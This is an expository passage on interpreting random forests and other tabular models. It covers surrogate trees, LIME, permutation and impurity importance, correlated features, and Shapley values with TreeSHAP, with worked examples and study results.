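Pruning removes any split that has no training case on one side. Many of these splits concern impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man, for which the forest still makes a prediction. Pruning cut the average number of leaves from 567 to 33 and barely changed accuracy on new cases (80.3%, against 80.4% for the forests). But the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest where there were no training cases, and an unusual new applicant may fall there.

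Vidal and colleagues also offer a faster version that still guarantees a perfect match, but its trees are about 20% larger. It took less than a minute on a dataset with 50 features and more than 130,000 cases. However, the forests tested had only ten shallow trees, while an ordinary forest has hundreds of deep ones.

These results partly support Rudin's second step, because when the exact tree is small, the bank can use it instead of the forest. However, nobody could have known before running the algorithm that the forest had such a short equivalent, so a model that looks like a black box may only be written in a needlessly long form.

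### Surrogate trees and extracted rules

Most analysts settle for an approximate copy. To build a surrogate tree, they run the forest on a set of inputs and train a small tree on those inputs, using the forest's predictions in place of the true outcomes. They then measure fidelity on inputs that the tree has not seen. This method requires no access to the forest's structure.

Rule extraction starts from the forest's own trees. The inTrees method, for example, writes out the paths from root to leaf as rules and deletes conditions that add nothing. It then picks the rule with the lowest error, breaking ties in favor of rules that cover more cases and have fewer conditions. It sets aside the cases covered by that rule and repeats the search on the rest, which produces a rule list. Because inTrees judges its rules against the true outcomes rather than the forest's predictions, the list can disagree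 with the forest.

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, November 2026) compared 12 such methods on 11 kinds of simulated data and 67 real datasets. Each forest had 500 trees. The researchers measured how closely each method reproduced the forest's predictions and, separately, how closely its choice of variables resembled the forest's.

No method was best on every measure. When the outcome was a number, SLIM, which fits a shallow tree with a small additive model in each leaf, matched the forest's predictions most closely on 23 of 28 real datasets. For classification, inTrees had the best average rank. The method that best matched the forest's use of variables picks the most typical of the 500 trees. That tree often matched the forest's numerical predictions poorly, and in one simulation it had 671 splits. In another simulation, where the outcome depended on an either-or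 combination of two variables, the method with the best predictions used variables quite differently from the forest. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that agreement on predictions does not justify treating a surrogate's decisions as the forest's own.

Their main results are rankings, so the top-ranked method on a dataset may still copy the forest poorly. Some methods also failed often. Node harvest, for example, produced results on only 13 of the 28 datasets with numerical outcomes.

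A surrogate may also have high fidelity simply because it and the forest are both usually right. If a forest is right about 85% of cases and an unrelated rule list is right about 84%, the two must agree on at least 69%, because they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. *An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations* (2023) tested this idea on several datasets. One program, GLocalX, built rules from explanations of a random forest, while another, JRip, learned rules from the data without using the forest. JRip's rules matched the forest about as well as GLocalX's, and better on census data about income, though JRip had the advantage of training on 80% of the data, compared with 20% for GLocalX. On the census data, the two sets of rules were very different despite their similar fidelity, so at most one of them could resemble how the forest makes its predictions.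 A useful test of a surrogate would therefore compare its fidelity with that of a readable model trained without the forest.

### LIME

A surrogate that has to imitate the forest only near one applicant can be much simpler. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They agree with Rudin that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the model in full, so they ask that it be faithful near the case being explained.

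LIME looks for a simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L is the error of g in imitating the black box f, with more weight π on cases near the one in question, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For tables of numbers, the standard software works as follows, according to Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*:

1. Divide each feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data.
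2. Invent 5,000 cases. For each feature separately, pick a bin at random and then a value inside it.
3. Run the black box on every invented case.
4. Describe each invented case by a row of ones and zeros, with a one wherever it falls in the same bin as the applicant.
5. Give a case that differs from the applicant in k bins the weight exp(−k/2ν²), where ν² is three quarters of the number of features.
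6. Fit a linear model to the ones and zeros and report its largest coefficients.

Step 2 ignores correlations between features, so the invented cases may include twenty-year-olds with thirty years of employment. Step 5 is also less local than the method's name suggests. A case that differs from the applicant in every feature still has a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, compared with 1 for a case that shares all the applicant's bins.

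Garreau and von Luxburg show that, with equal weights and many samples, each LIME coefficient becomes the black box's average output when the feature is in the applicant's bin, minus its average output when the feature is in any other bin. This works well for linear models, because the coefficients are proportional to the model's own and features the model doesn't use get zero. On the loan forest, whose score is a simple sum, LIME would correctly give applicant A +1/3 for income, +1/3 for the clean record and −1/3 for the short employment history.

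However, Garreau and von Luxburg find misleading artefacts on models made of trees, possibly because the explanation depends only on which bins the applicant's values fall into. Suppose a model approves incomes of $35,000 or more and uses nothing else, while LIME's third bin runs from $30,000 to $50,000. The model refuses an applicant who earns $31,000 and approves one who earns $49,000, but both get the same coefficient. If invented incomes are spread evenly within the bin, that coefficient is about 0.75 − 0.33 = 0.42. The refused applicant would read that an income in this range counted in favour of approval, even though income was the only reason for the refusal.

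The size of the coefficients also depends on ν. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), advises against taking the values too seriously.

LIME can still help find possible problems with a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a text classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. They then checked the data and found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. This check did not depend on LIME's coefficients being accurate.

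### Explanations tested against a known answer

An explanation of a black box is hard to grade because nobody has the right answer to compare it with. An EBM can supply that answer because its tables give each feature's exact contribution. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, September 2026) used this property in a study of 442,067 Americans who answered a 2022 health survey. The task was to identify the 5.7% who reported a past heart attack.

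The study first compared the accuracy of ten models. Its measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random person with a past heart attack gets a higher score than a random person without one. The table shows six of the models, including TabICL, a neural network trained in advance to classify many kinds of tables.

| Model | All 39 features | Without two post-diagnosis features | 15 self-reported features |
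|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.891 | 0.841 | 0.819 |
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.841 | 0.818 |
| EBM | 0.893 | 0.843 | 0.823 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.893 | 0.843 | 0.822 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.893 | 0.844 | 0.822 |
| TabICL | 0.893 | 0.844 | 0.822 |

The two features in the middle column's heading are an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, both of which may be consequences of the heart attack. Removing them lowered every model's performance by about 0.05, many times more than the difference between any two models. The EBM was no worse than any other model, within a margin of 0.005 that the researchers had set in advance. It took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes. On 430,755 answers from 2023, no model's performance fell by more than 0.002.

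The EBM shared some faults with the ensembles. At the chosen threshold, it detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's, and XGBoost had nearly the same gap. The researchers reduced the EBM's gap to about one percentage point by editing its sex terms and adjusting its constant for each sex. Using separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well for both models. The researchers added error margins meant to include the right answer 90% of the time. For people over 60, the margins included it only 82% of the time until the researchers calibrated them separately by age and sex.

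The test of explanations compared rankings of the features by overall importance. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of features in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair.

- TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values from the structure of the trees, reached 0.884. The researchers ran it on XGBoost.
- KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from queries alone, reached 0.870 with 500 samples and 0.724 with 25. They ran it on the EBM itself.
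- LIME, also run on the EBM, stayed at about 0.63 however many samples it used.

A τ of 0.87 means that about 93% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.63 means about 81%. LIME's ten most important features overlapped with the true ten by 0.45 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. This means the lists shared about six features. Bin Tareaf and colleagues say LIME got roughly half of the ten wrong, which slightly overstates the error.

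These three figures do not measure the same kind of error. The TreeSHAP figure compares an explanation of XGBoost with the importances of a different model. The two models' predictions were very highly correlated, but the models may still divide credit differently among related features, so TreeSHAP could explain XGBoost perfectly and still score below 1. Only the KernelSHAP result shows a method slowly approaching a known answer about the model it explains.

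LIME's plateau probably has another cause. More samples bring LIME closer to its own target, which is a comparison of bins in an invented population whose features are uncorrelated, and there is no reason for that target to equal the EBM's importances. The result is a reason not to read LIME's output as a ranking of what the model relies on. It doesn't show that LIME calculates its own target badly, and a global ranking can't show whether the explanation given to any one person was right.

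### When a local explanation rules anything out

Even an explanation computed without error may reveal little about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, using a theory they first developed in 2025. The theory represents what the recipient already knows as a set of models that might be in use, such as all decision trees. Learning the decision for one applicant rules out the models that would have given a different decision, and an explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation.

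An explanation counts as informative only if it also limits what the model could predict for other people. More exactly, the remaining models could give various patterns of predictions on a random sample of n other inputs. The explanation is informative if it has a positive probability of ruling out at least one of those patterns.

Shapley values fail this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's Shapley values, as SHAP usually defines them, depend only on the model's average output and its output on inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put each person in the sample in their own tiny leaf that contains none of those inputs, and give them any prediction without changing the Shapley values. The same failure occurs even for additive models if their curves can be arbitrarily jagged, and it remains with any finite number of explanations.

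If the recipient knows that the tree has depth K or less, Shapley values become informative, because a tree with at most 2ᴷ leaves cannot fit everything. This may not help much with forests, because the proof relies on samples of about 2ᴷ people. A forest of 500 trees of depth six is equivalent to a single tree, but in general we can only guarantee that this tree has depth at most 3,000, and a sample of 2³⁰⁰⁰ people is far more than have ever lived.

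A rule describing a model's decisions tells an applicant more if it has no exceptions. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that its model approves 95% of people with an income over $50,000 and a clean record. If the model can be arbitrarily complex, any particular person could be an exception, so the rule doesn't establish the decision for anyone. If the bank can truthfully say 100%, the applicant knows the decision for everyone the rule covers, however complex the model is. Similarly, an example of a slightly different applicant whom the model would refuse reveals only that one decision. If it is the closest such example, the applicant also knows that the model would approve everyone closer.

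These results support the reply to Rudin, since exact statements about part of a model are informative even when no one can read the whole model. They also support her distrust of approximations, but only in a strict sense. Günther and colleagues ask what a recipient can exclude with certainty, and leave open what many explanations together might make probable. Real forests are also less contrived than the trees in the proofs, so a rule with 95% precision may well be reliable in practice. The test is also easy to pass, because an explanation that establishes the model's behaviour in one tiny region already counts as informative.

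Günther and colleagues note that practical searches for the closest refused applicant use shortcuts and so lack the guarantee that makes the answer informative. The owner of a forest has an alternative, because the decision can change only at the thresholds in the trees, and there are finitely many to search.

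## Which features matter to the model overall

The most common summary of a forest is a bar chart that ranks the features by importance. Readers use such charts to answer three questions: which features the model uses, how much information each feature carries about the outcome, and what causes the outcome.

A single bar on a feature-importance chart can't show all the ways a feature might matter. Suppose a bank records each applicant's income both per year and per month, and its model uses only the yearly figure. Monthly income then has no effect on the score, even though it predicts repayment just as well as yearly income. It adds nothing for someone who already knows the yearly figure. None of this shows whether a pay rise would make an applicant more likely to repay.

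### Impurity and permutation importance

Impurity importance adds up how much the splits on a feature improve the fit. The impurity I of a node measures how mixed its outcomes are, for example by their variance. When a split divides the n_t cases at node t into n_L on the left and n_R on the right, the impurity falls by

Δ(t) = I(t) − (n_L/n_t) I(left) − (n_R/n_t) I(right).

A feature's importance in one tree is the sum of (n_t/n) Δ(t) over all nodes that split on it, where n is the number of training cases. Its importance in the forest is the average over all the trees. For example, if half of 100 borrowers repaid and outcomes are coded as 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25. If a first split on income gives two groups of 50 with repayment rates of 80% and 20%, the variance in each is 0.16, so the split adds 0.09 to the importance of income.

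Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced along with random forests, works on any model. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases, leaves the other columns alone, and measures how much worse the predictions become:

VI(j) = average loss with feature j shuffled − average loss on the original data.

The loss may be the squared error or the share of cases classified wrongly. In the conditional version, the new value of feature j comes from cases that have the same values of the other features. The two versions give the same result if feature j is independent of the other features.

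Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, found that popular programs use three different definitions of permutation importance. Scikit-learn measures the whole forest's error on separate test data, while the R package ranger measures each tree's error on the cases left out of that tree's sample. The three versions approach different quantities as the data grow, so they can rank features differently. One older package also divides the result by its standard deviation, which can make a useless feature look important because the standard deviation for such a feature is close to zero.

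### Features with many possible split points

Impurity importance favours features that can be split in many places. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) showed this in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, using simulated samples of 120 cases with a yes/no outcome. One feature was continuous, and the other four had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first experiment, no feature was related to the outcome, so a fair measure would score them all equally. Over 1,000 samples, the continuous feature and the features with many categories had clearly higher impurity importance on average.

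This happens because the algorithm tries every split and keeps the best one. A feature with two categories allows one split, a feature with four allows seven, and a feature with ten allows 511. A continuous feature with 120 distinct values allows 119. When a feature allows more splits, the algorithm is more likely to find one that looks good by chance.

In the second experiment, only the two-category feature affected the outcome. Impurity importance failed to identify it even when the outcome's probability was 30% in one category and 70% in the other. Permutation importance did better because it averages close to zero for a useless feature. But it varied more from sample to sample for features with many categories, so a useless feature could still rank first by chance. The table shows how often the relevant feature ranked first.

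| Probability of the outcome in the two categories | Breiman's forest | Forest with unbiased splits |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19.4% | 37.0% |
| 40% and 60% | 41.3% | 72.9% |
| 35% and 65% | 70.1% | 94.3% |
| 30% and 70% | 92.8% | 99.4% |

With the weakest signal, Breiman's forest did no better than picking one of the five features at random. The alternative forest chooses the feature for each split with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories. It also draws its samples without replacement, because repeated cases exaggerate chance associations. The bias also affected predictions. With the strongest signal, Breiman's forest misclassified 40.3% of new cases and the alternative 33.8%, while the lowest possible error was 30%.

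In *Just add noise*, Li and Melikechi (2026) proved that a related bias persists however much data there is. Their example is y = x + z + noise, where x is continuous, z takes two values, and x, z and the noise each have a variance of 1, so y has a variance of 3. Trees grown to full size fit the training data perfectly, so the importances must add up to 3. A path can split on z only once, which removes a variance of 1. The splits on x remove the remaining variance of 2, half of which is noise, so x gets two thirds of the total importance and z gets one third, although they matter equally.

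The proposed remedy is to add a tiny random number to each value of a categorical feature before training, which gives every feature about the same number of possible splits. In simulations with 50 independent features, ten of them relevant, this raised the chance that a relevant feature outranked an irrelevant one from 80% to 94%. Cancer stage is a well-known predictor of survival in bladder cancer, but in data on 306 patients, an ordinary forest gave it a median rank of 36th out of 425 features. Adding the noise raised its median rank to first. On 51 other datasets, the noise hardly changed accuracy.

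In the example with x and z, the remedy gives each feature half of the importance. The ranking is now fair, but the total still includes the noise because the same cases are used both to choose the splits and to evaluate them. Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023) show this in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*. In a single tree, a feature's impurity importance divided by the variance of the outcome equals the share of variance that the splits on that feature explain in the training data.

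### A feature and its exact copy

Correlation causes a different problem, which also affects transparent models. Suppose y = bx + noise and a linear model has learned b correctly. Replacing x with an independent value x′ from the same population changes the prediction by b(x′ − x). The mean squared error therefore rises by b² times the average of (x′ − x)², which equals 2b²Var(x). With b = 2 and Var(x) = 1, the rise is 8.

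If we now add an exact copy of x as a second feature, the predictions depend only on the sum of the two weights, so the data cannot determine how to divide b between them. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, divides it equally, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². (It also shrinks the weights, but negligibly if the penalty is small.) Shuffling either feature alone now changes the prediction by half as much as shuffling x did before, so the error rises by 2(b/2)²Var(x) = 2, a quarter of the earlier figure.

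Other ways of dividing the weight give the same predictions for every real case but very different importances.

| Weights on x and its copy | Shuffle x alone | Shuffle the copy alone | Shuffle both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 and −3 | 50 | 18 | 8 |

Each row correctly describes what that model uses, but only the last column is the same for all three. Conditional importance would be zero for either feature in every row, because each feature determines the other's value. Retraining without one of them would not raise the error either. Retraining without both would raise it by b²Var(x) = 4, half the increase from shuffling, because a retrained model predicts the average while a model with shuffled inputs uses wrong values.

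Partial overlap produces a milder version of this effect. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) reports that, in an additive model, the permutation importance of two positively correlated features falls as their correlation rises. If both have a variance of 1 and the same covariance τ with the outcome, least squares gives each a coefficient of τ/(1 + c), where c is their correlation. The importance of each is then 2τ²/(1 + c)², which falls to a quarter of its value at c = 0 as c approaches 1.

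### What a forest predicts for impossible cases

Shuffling one of two copies of a feature creates cases that can't exist, such as x = 0.9 with a copy of 0.1. A linear model's predictions for these cases follow from its weights. If the weights are equal and add up to 1, it predicts 0.5, the average of the two values.

A forest's predictions depend on accidents of training. Suppose y = x, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a tree sorts cases into four equal ranges, predicting the middle of each. It splits at 0.5 first and then at 0.25 or 0.75. At each split it may use x or the copy, since both separate the training cases equally well. Four such trees agree on every real case but disagree on this impossible one:

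- If both splits use x, the tree predicts 0.875.
- If the first uses x and the second uses the copy, it predicts 0.625.
- If the first uses the copy and the second uses x, it predicts 0.375.
- If both use the copy, it predicts 0.125.

The forest's average depends on how many trees of each kind it contains, and that mix can differ between regions of the data. Unlike the linear model, the forest has no single pair of weights to inspect.

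Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that this kind of extrapolation explains misleading importance scores for features that are correlated but not identical. They simulated 2,000 cases with ten features between 0 and 1. Features 1 to 5 each had a coefficient of 1, and the other five had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When all the features were independent, forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. Hooker and Mentch then gave features 1 and 2 a correlation of 0.9 without changing the coefficients. Linear models still ranked the features correctly, but over 50 simulations, forests and neural networks ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3 to 5 on average, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2.

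In a smaller test, the outcome depended only on feature 1, which was correlated with feature 2. Where there were data, the forest's predictions depended little on feature 2. But there were no data where one feature was high and the other low, so each tree used an average from cases where both were high or both were low, depending on its splits. Shuffling feature 2 moved many cases into these empty regions and changed their predictions, which made feature 2 look important even though the outcome didn't depend on it.

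Linear models are safe in these tests because their form matches the simulated data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli, Rudin and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a regression's importances were less reliable than a forest's. In a dataset of 506 Boston house-price records, a linear regression with products of pairs of features explained 92% of the variance in test data, and a forest explained 80%. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the regression's squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is about 84, so the shuffled model was far worse than always guessing the average price. When the researchers kept the shuffled values plausible, the error rose by 0.72. The forest's importances changed much less between the two methods.

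The difference probably arises because a product of two features in a regression can become enormous outside the data, while a forest only averages training outcomes. The forest's predictions at impossible points are therefore arbitrary but bounded, whereas the regression's can be absurd, even though they follow predictably from its formula.

### Corrections for correlated features

One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among similar cases. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, use each tree's split points to group cases by the features correlated with the one being shuffled, then shuffle within each group. They tested this on a linear outcome with twelve features, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with each other. Ordinary permutation importance greatly overstated all four, including one with a coefficient of zero. The conditional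 version came much closer to the true pattern but still favoured the correlated features somewhat. A tree's first split considers each feature on its own, so a feature correlated with an important one can appear near the top of the tree.

Borgonovo and colleagues instead predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors, after a transformation that keeps the new values within the observed range. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the correct conditional importance of features 1 and 2 falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when their correlation rises to 0.9. The new method's estimates nearly matched these values for linear models and neural networks but varied more for forests. The method is proven to work when the dependence between features follows a Gaussian copula. The simulated features met this assumption, but real features may not.

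Hooker and Mentch recommend either conditional methods or retraining the model without the feature. Every alternative needs at least one more model, which is why a later version of their paper, written with Zhou, has "There Is No Free Variable Importance" in its title. When they compared the methods on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature seemed important when they shuffled it in the trained forest, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and retrained. The retrained forest probably used how warm the air feels instead, which the dataset also records. Bénard and colleagues offer a faster method that approximates the result of retraining without growing a new forest for each feature.

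Retraining without a feature measures what it adds to the others. If a forest relies heavily on temperature but could predict well without it after retraining, the low score correctly reflects how little information temperature adds, but understates how much the original forest uses it. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) instead removes the features correlated with a feature when measuring its importance. In the example with the exact copy, a model refitted on x alone would give x the full 8, while its conditional importance is zero because x adds nothing to its copy. Both figures are correct. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test for detecting when a forest's importance scores are biased.

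Impurity importance is too low for correlated features because credit for the same splits is divided among them. In simulations by Agarwal and colleagues with a weak signal and strong correlation, impurity importance ranked uncorrelated features that had no effect on the outcome above the features that determined it.

Their own measure, MDI+, treats a tree's splits as inputs to a linear regression. It adds the original features, refits all the weights with a penalty, and scores each feature's contribution on cases left out of the fit. In simulations, it often separated relevant from irrelevant features over 10% better than the closest competitor. The researchers also ranked 5,000 genes as predictors of how 472 cancer cell lines respond to 24 drugs, repeating the ranking on 32 random divisions of the data. For 22 of the drugs, MDI+ had the most stable top ten, meaning that the fewest different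 genes appeared in it across the divisions.

The refitted model usually predicted better than the original forest, but MDI+ describes only the refitted model, so a bank can't use it to learn which features its existing forest relies on.

Simpler corrections keep the original forest. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, remove the bias towards features with many categories with little extra computation. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) recalculates impurity importance on the cases left out of each tree's sample. Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2026), in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, note that existing theory for corrected impurity scores shows only that irrelevant features score zero on average, not that relevant features will stand out.

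### What coefficients show

A linear model's coefficients show exactly how the model uses each feature, and a feature with a coefficient of zero has no effect on the score. In logistic regression, a coefficient determines how much a given change in the feature changes the log-odds. The resulting change in probability also depends on the applicant's initial probability.

Comparing coefficients requires a common scale. Suppose a model adds 0.00002 to the score for each dollar of income and subtracts 1.5 for a past default. The income coefficient is small only because a dollar is a small unit. If incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000, a typical difference in income changes the score by 0.6. If 10% of applicants have a past default, that feature has a standard deviation of 0.3, and multiplying it by 1.5 gives 0.45. Income therefore accounts for more of the variation among applicants, although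 a past default changes the score of a person who has one by more than a typical difference in income does. Both comparisons could change in a different population, even with the same coefficients.

An additive model also needs a convention for the height of its curves, because raising one curve and lowering another by the same amount leaves every score unchanged. The usual solution is to shift each curve so that it averages zero over a stated population and add the amount removed to the constant. The spread of a centred curve then shows how much that feature moves the scores. If the model's errors are unrelated to the feature, shuffling the feature's values raises the squared error by 2Var(f(x)), where f is the curve. Centring doesn't fix the curves of two features that are exact copies, because moving any shape from one curve to the other still leaves the scores unchanged.

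When a model multiplies two features together, the coefficient of each also depends on where the other's zero is set. In the score 2u + 3v + uv, the coefficient of u is 2, which is its effect only when v = 0. If v averages 4, the effect of u at that average is 2 + 4 = 6. Rewriting the model with v measured from its average changes the coefficient of u from 2 to 6 without changing any prediction.

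A coefficient alone does not show how much information its feature adds. For a linear model whose features are linearly related, Hooker and Mentch prove that the conditional importance of a feature with coefficient β is 2β² times the variance left in that feature once the others are known. A correlation of 0.9 between two features leaves about a fifth of that variance, which explains why the importance falls from 0.167 to 0.033 in their simulation. A reader therefore also needs a measure of how well the other features predict this one.

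Neither kind of model can identify causes without further assumptions. Strobl and colleagues (2008) describe a study by Silber and Rosenbaum in which hospitals with more complications after surgery also had more deaths. The association disappeared once the researchers took the severity of patients' illnesses into account, because hospitals that treat sicker patients have more of both. If the records didn't include severity, a linear model would give complications a clear positive coefficient, and a forest would rank them as important, even by the conditional measure. Both results would correctly describe the model and the information in the records, but neither would show that complications caused the deaths.

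Including more features can also hide a cause. If a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, a model that includes blood pressure after treatment may give the drug a coefficient of zero. The drug adds no information once blood pressure is known, but withholding it would still lead to more strokes.

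## How much each feature contributed to one prediction

Importance scores average over many applicants, so applicant A can't learn from them how the loan forest produced a score of 2/3. A feature attribution splits a single prediction into positive and negative amounts, one for each feature. The best-known attributions are Shapley values, which the SHAP package computes.

### The Shapley value

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a team game among the players. Suppose the players join the team one at a time. Each gets the amount by which the winnings change when they join, averaged over every order in which the players could have joined. For a prediction, the features take the place of the players, and "joining" means that the analyst reveals the feature's value. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

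φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The value function v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. A model needs a value for every feature, so the analyst has to decide what it should predict when some are missing. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare three choices:

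- The conditional version averages the predictions for people who share the applicant's values on S.
- The interventional version keeps the applicant's values on S and copies the rest from a randomly drawn person, even if the combination is implausible.
- The baseline version copies the rest from one fixed reference person.

The conditional and interventional versions give the same Shapley values if the features are independent, but usually give different values otherwise. In both versions, the values add up to the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction.

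Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, argue for Shapley values as the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions sum to the model's output, missing features receive none, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature has a larger effect. This argument assumes a value function, so it doesn't help an analyst choose one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

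The loan forest is small enough to work through by hand. Applicant A has a high income, a clean record and a short employment history. Suppose the three features are independent and half of applicants have each one. The table shows the forest's average score and the share of applicants it approves, given which of A's features the analyst has revealed.

| Revealed about A | Average score | Share approved |
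|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Income | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Record | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Employment | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Income and record | 5/6 | 1 |
| Income and employment | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Record and employment | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three | 2/3 | 1 |

Revealing A's income raises the average score by 1/6 at every stage, so income's Shapley value for the score is +1/6. The record also gets +1/6, and employment gets −1/6. The three values add up to 1/6, the difference between A's score of 2/3 and the mean of 1/2.

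For the decision, the order in which the features are revealed matters. Revealing income raises the share approved by 1/4 if it comes first or second, and by 1/2 if it comes last. Income is last in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is (4 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/2)/6 = 1/3. The record's value is also 1/3, and employment's is −1/6. The three values add up to 1/2, the difference between A's certain approval and the average approval rate.

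### Linear and additive models

In an additive model, the order never matters if the features are independent. Whatever the analyst has already revealed, revealing feature j replaces the average of its curve with the curve's height at the applicant's value. The Shapley value is therefore

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the population.

In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times the applicant's distance from the average. If a model adds 0.00002 to the score for each dollar of income, and the average income is $50,000, an applicant with $80,000 gets +0.6 for income. In an explainable boosting machine without pairwise terms, each feature's Shapley value is the height of its centred curve at the applicant's value, so the plot shows it directly.

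The formula holds for the interventional version even when features are correlated, but it can fail for the conditional version because revealing one feature's value also changes what the analyst expects of the others.

If a model includes interactions, each Shapley value mixes several effects. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, describe it as the feature's own effect plus half of each pair effect and an equal share of each larger group's effect. The earlier model gives a score of 1 only to applicants with both a high income and a clean record. Suppose half of applicants have a high income and half have a clean record. For someone with both, income, record and the pair each add 0.25 to the score, so each feature's Shapley value is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. If the applicant has a high income but a past default, the pair effect is −0.25, and income's Shapley value is 0.25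 − 0.125 = 0.125. The effects can also cancel, so a value of zero doesn't show that the feature had no influence.

### How TreeSHAP works

Calculating Shapley values directly from the definition takes far too long for most models, because 100 features form about 10³⁰ sets. Before Lundberg and colleagues published their algorithm, TreeSHAP, the only fast alternative for trees that they knew of was the Saabas method. It follows the applicant down the tree and credits each change in the average prediction to the feature tested at that point. In effect, it considers the features only in the order they are tested.

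That can give perverse results, as Lundberg and colleagues showed with a tree that predicts disease risk. The risk is 80 for patients with both fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else, with equal numbers of patients in all four groups. The tree tests for fever first. For a patient with both symptoms, the average risk goes from 20 to 40 to 80, so Saabas gives fever 20 and cough 40. Now suppose a cough adds another 10 to the risk, so the new tree tests for it first. The average goes from 25 to 50 to 90, and the cough's share falls from 40 to 25 even though its effect has grown. Its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

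In a survey of 34 people who saw the first tree, the most common answer split the 60 points into 30 for each feature, which matches the Shapley values. This result supports Shapley values only as a way to divide credit between two symmetric features.

TreeSHAP works as follows:

1. Take one tree at a time. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so the results for separate trees can simply be added.
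2. For a given set of known features, send the applicant down the tree. At a test on a known feature, follow the applicant's branch. At a test on an unknown feature, follow both branches, and weight each by the share of training cases that took it. The weighted average of the leaves is v(S).
3. Instead of repeating step 2 for every set, handle all sets in one pass. For each feature on the current path, record whether the applicant would continue down the path if the feature were known, and what share of cases would continue if it were unknown.
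4. Keep separate totals for sets of different sizes, because the Shapley formula weights them differently.
5. At each leaf, remove one feature at a time from the totals. Multiply the leaf's prediction by the difference that knowing the feature makes to the weight of that leaf, and add the result to the feature's Shapley value.

If a path tests the same feature twice, the algorithm merges the two entries. Its running time is proportional to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the greatest depth. The direct method takes time proportional to TL2ᴹ, where M is the number of features. For 500 trees of depth six with 64 leaves each, TLD² is only about 1.2 million. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction of an XGBoost model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth ten in 0.08 seconds.

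Newer algorithms depend less on tree depth. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) replaces the random orders with a probability p. If each other feature is revealed with probability p, the average effect of feature i is a polynomial in p, and averaging this polynomial over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. A weighted sum of the polynomial's values at eight well-chosen points gives that average exactly for paths with up to 16 different features, and in practice eight points were enough for deeper trees too. On 12 XGBoost models, the method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. The researchers have added it to XGBoost.

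### Correlated features and the two versions of TreeSHAP

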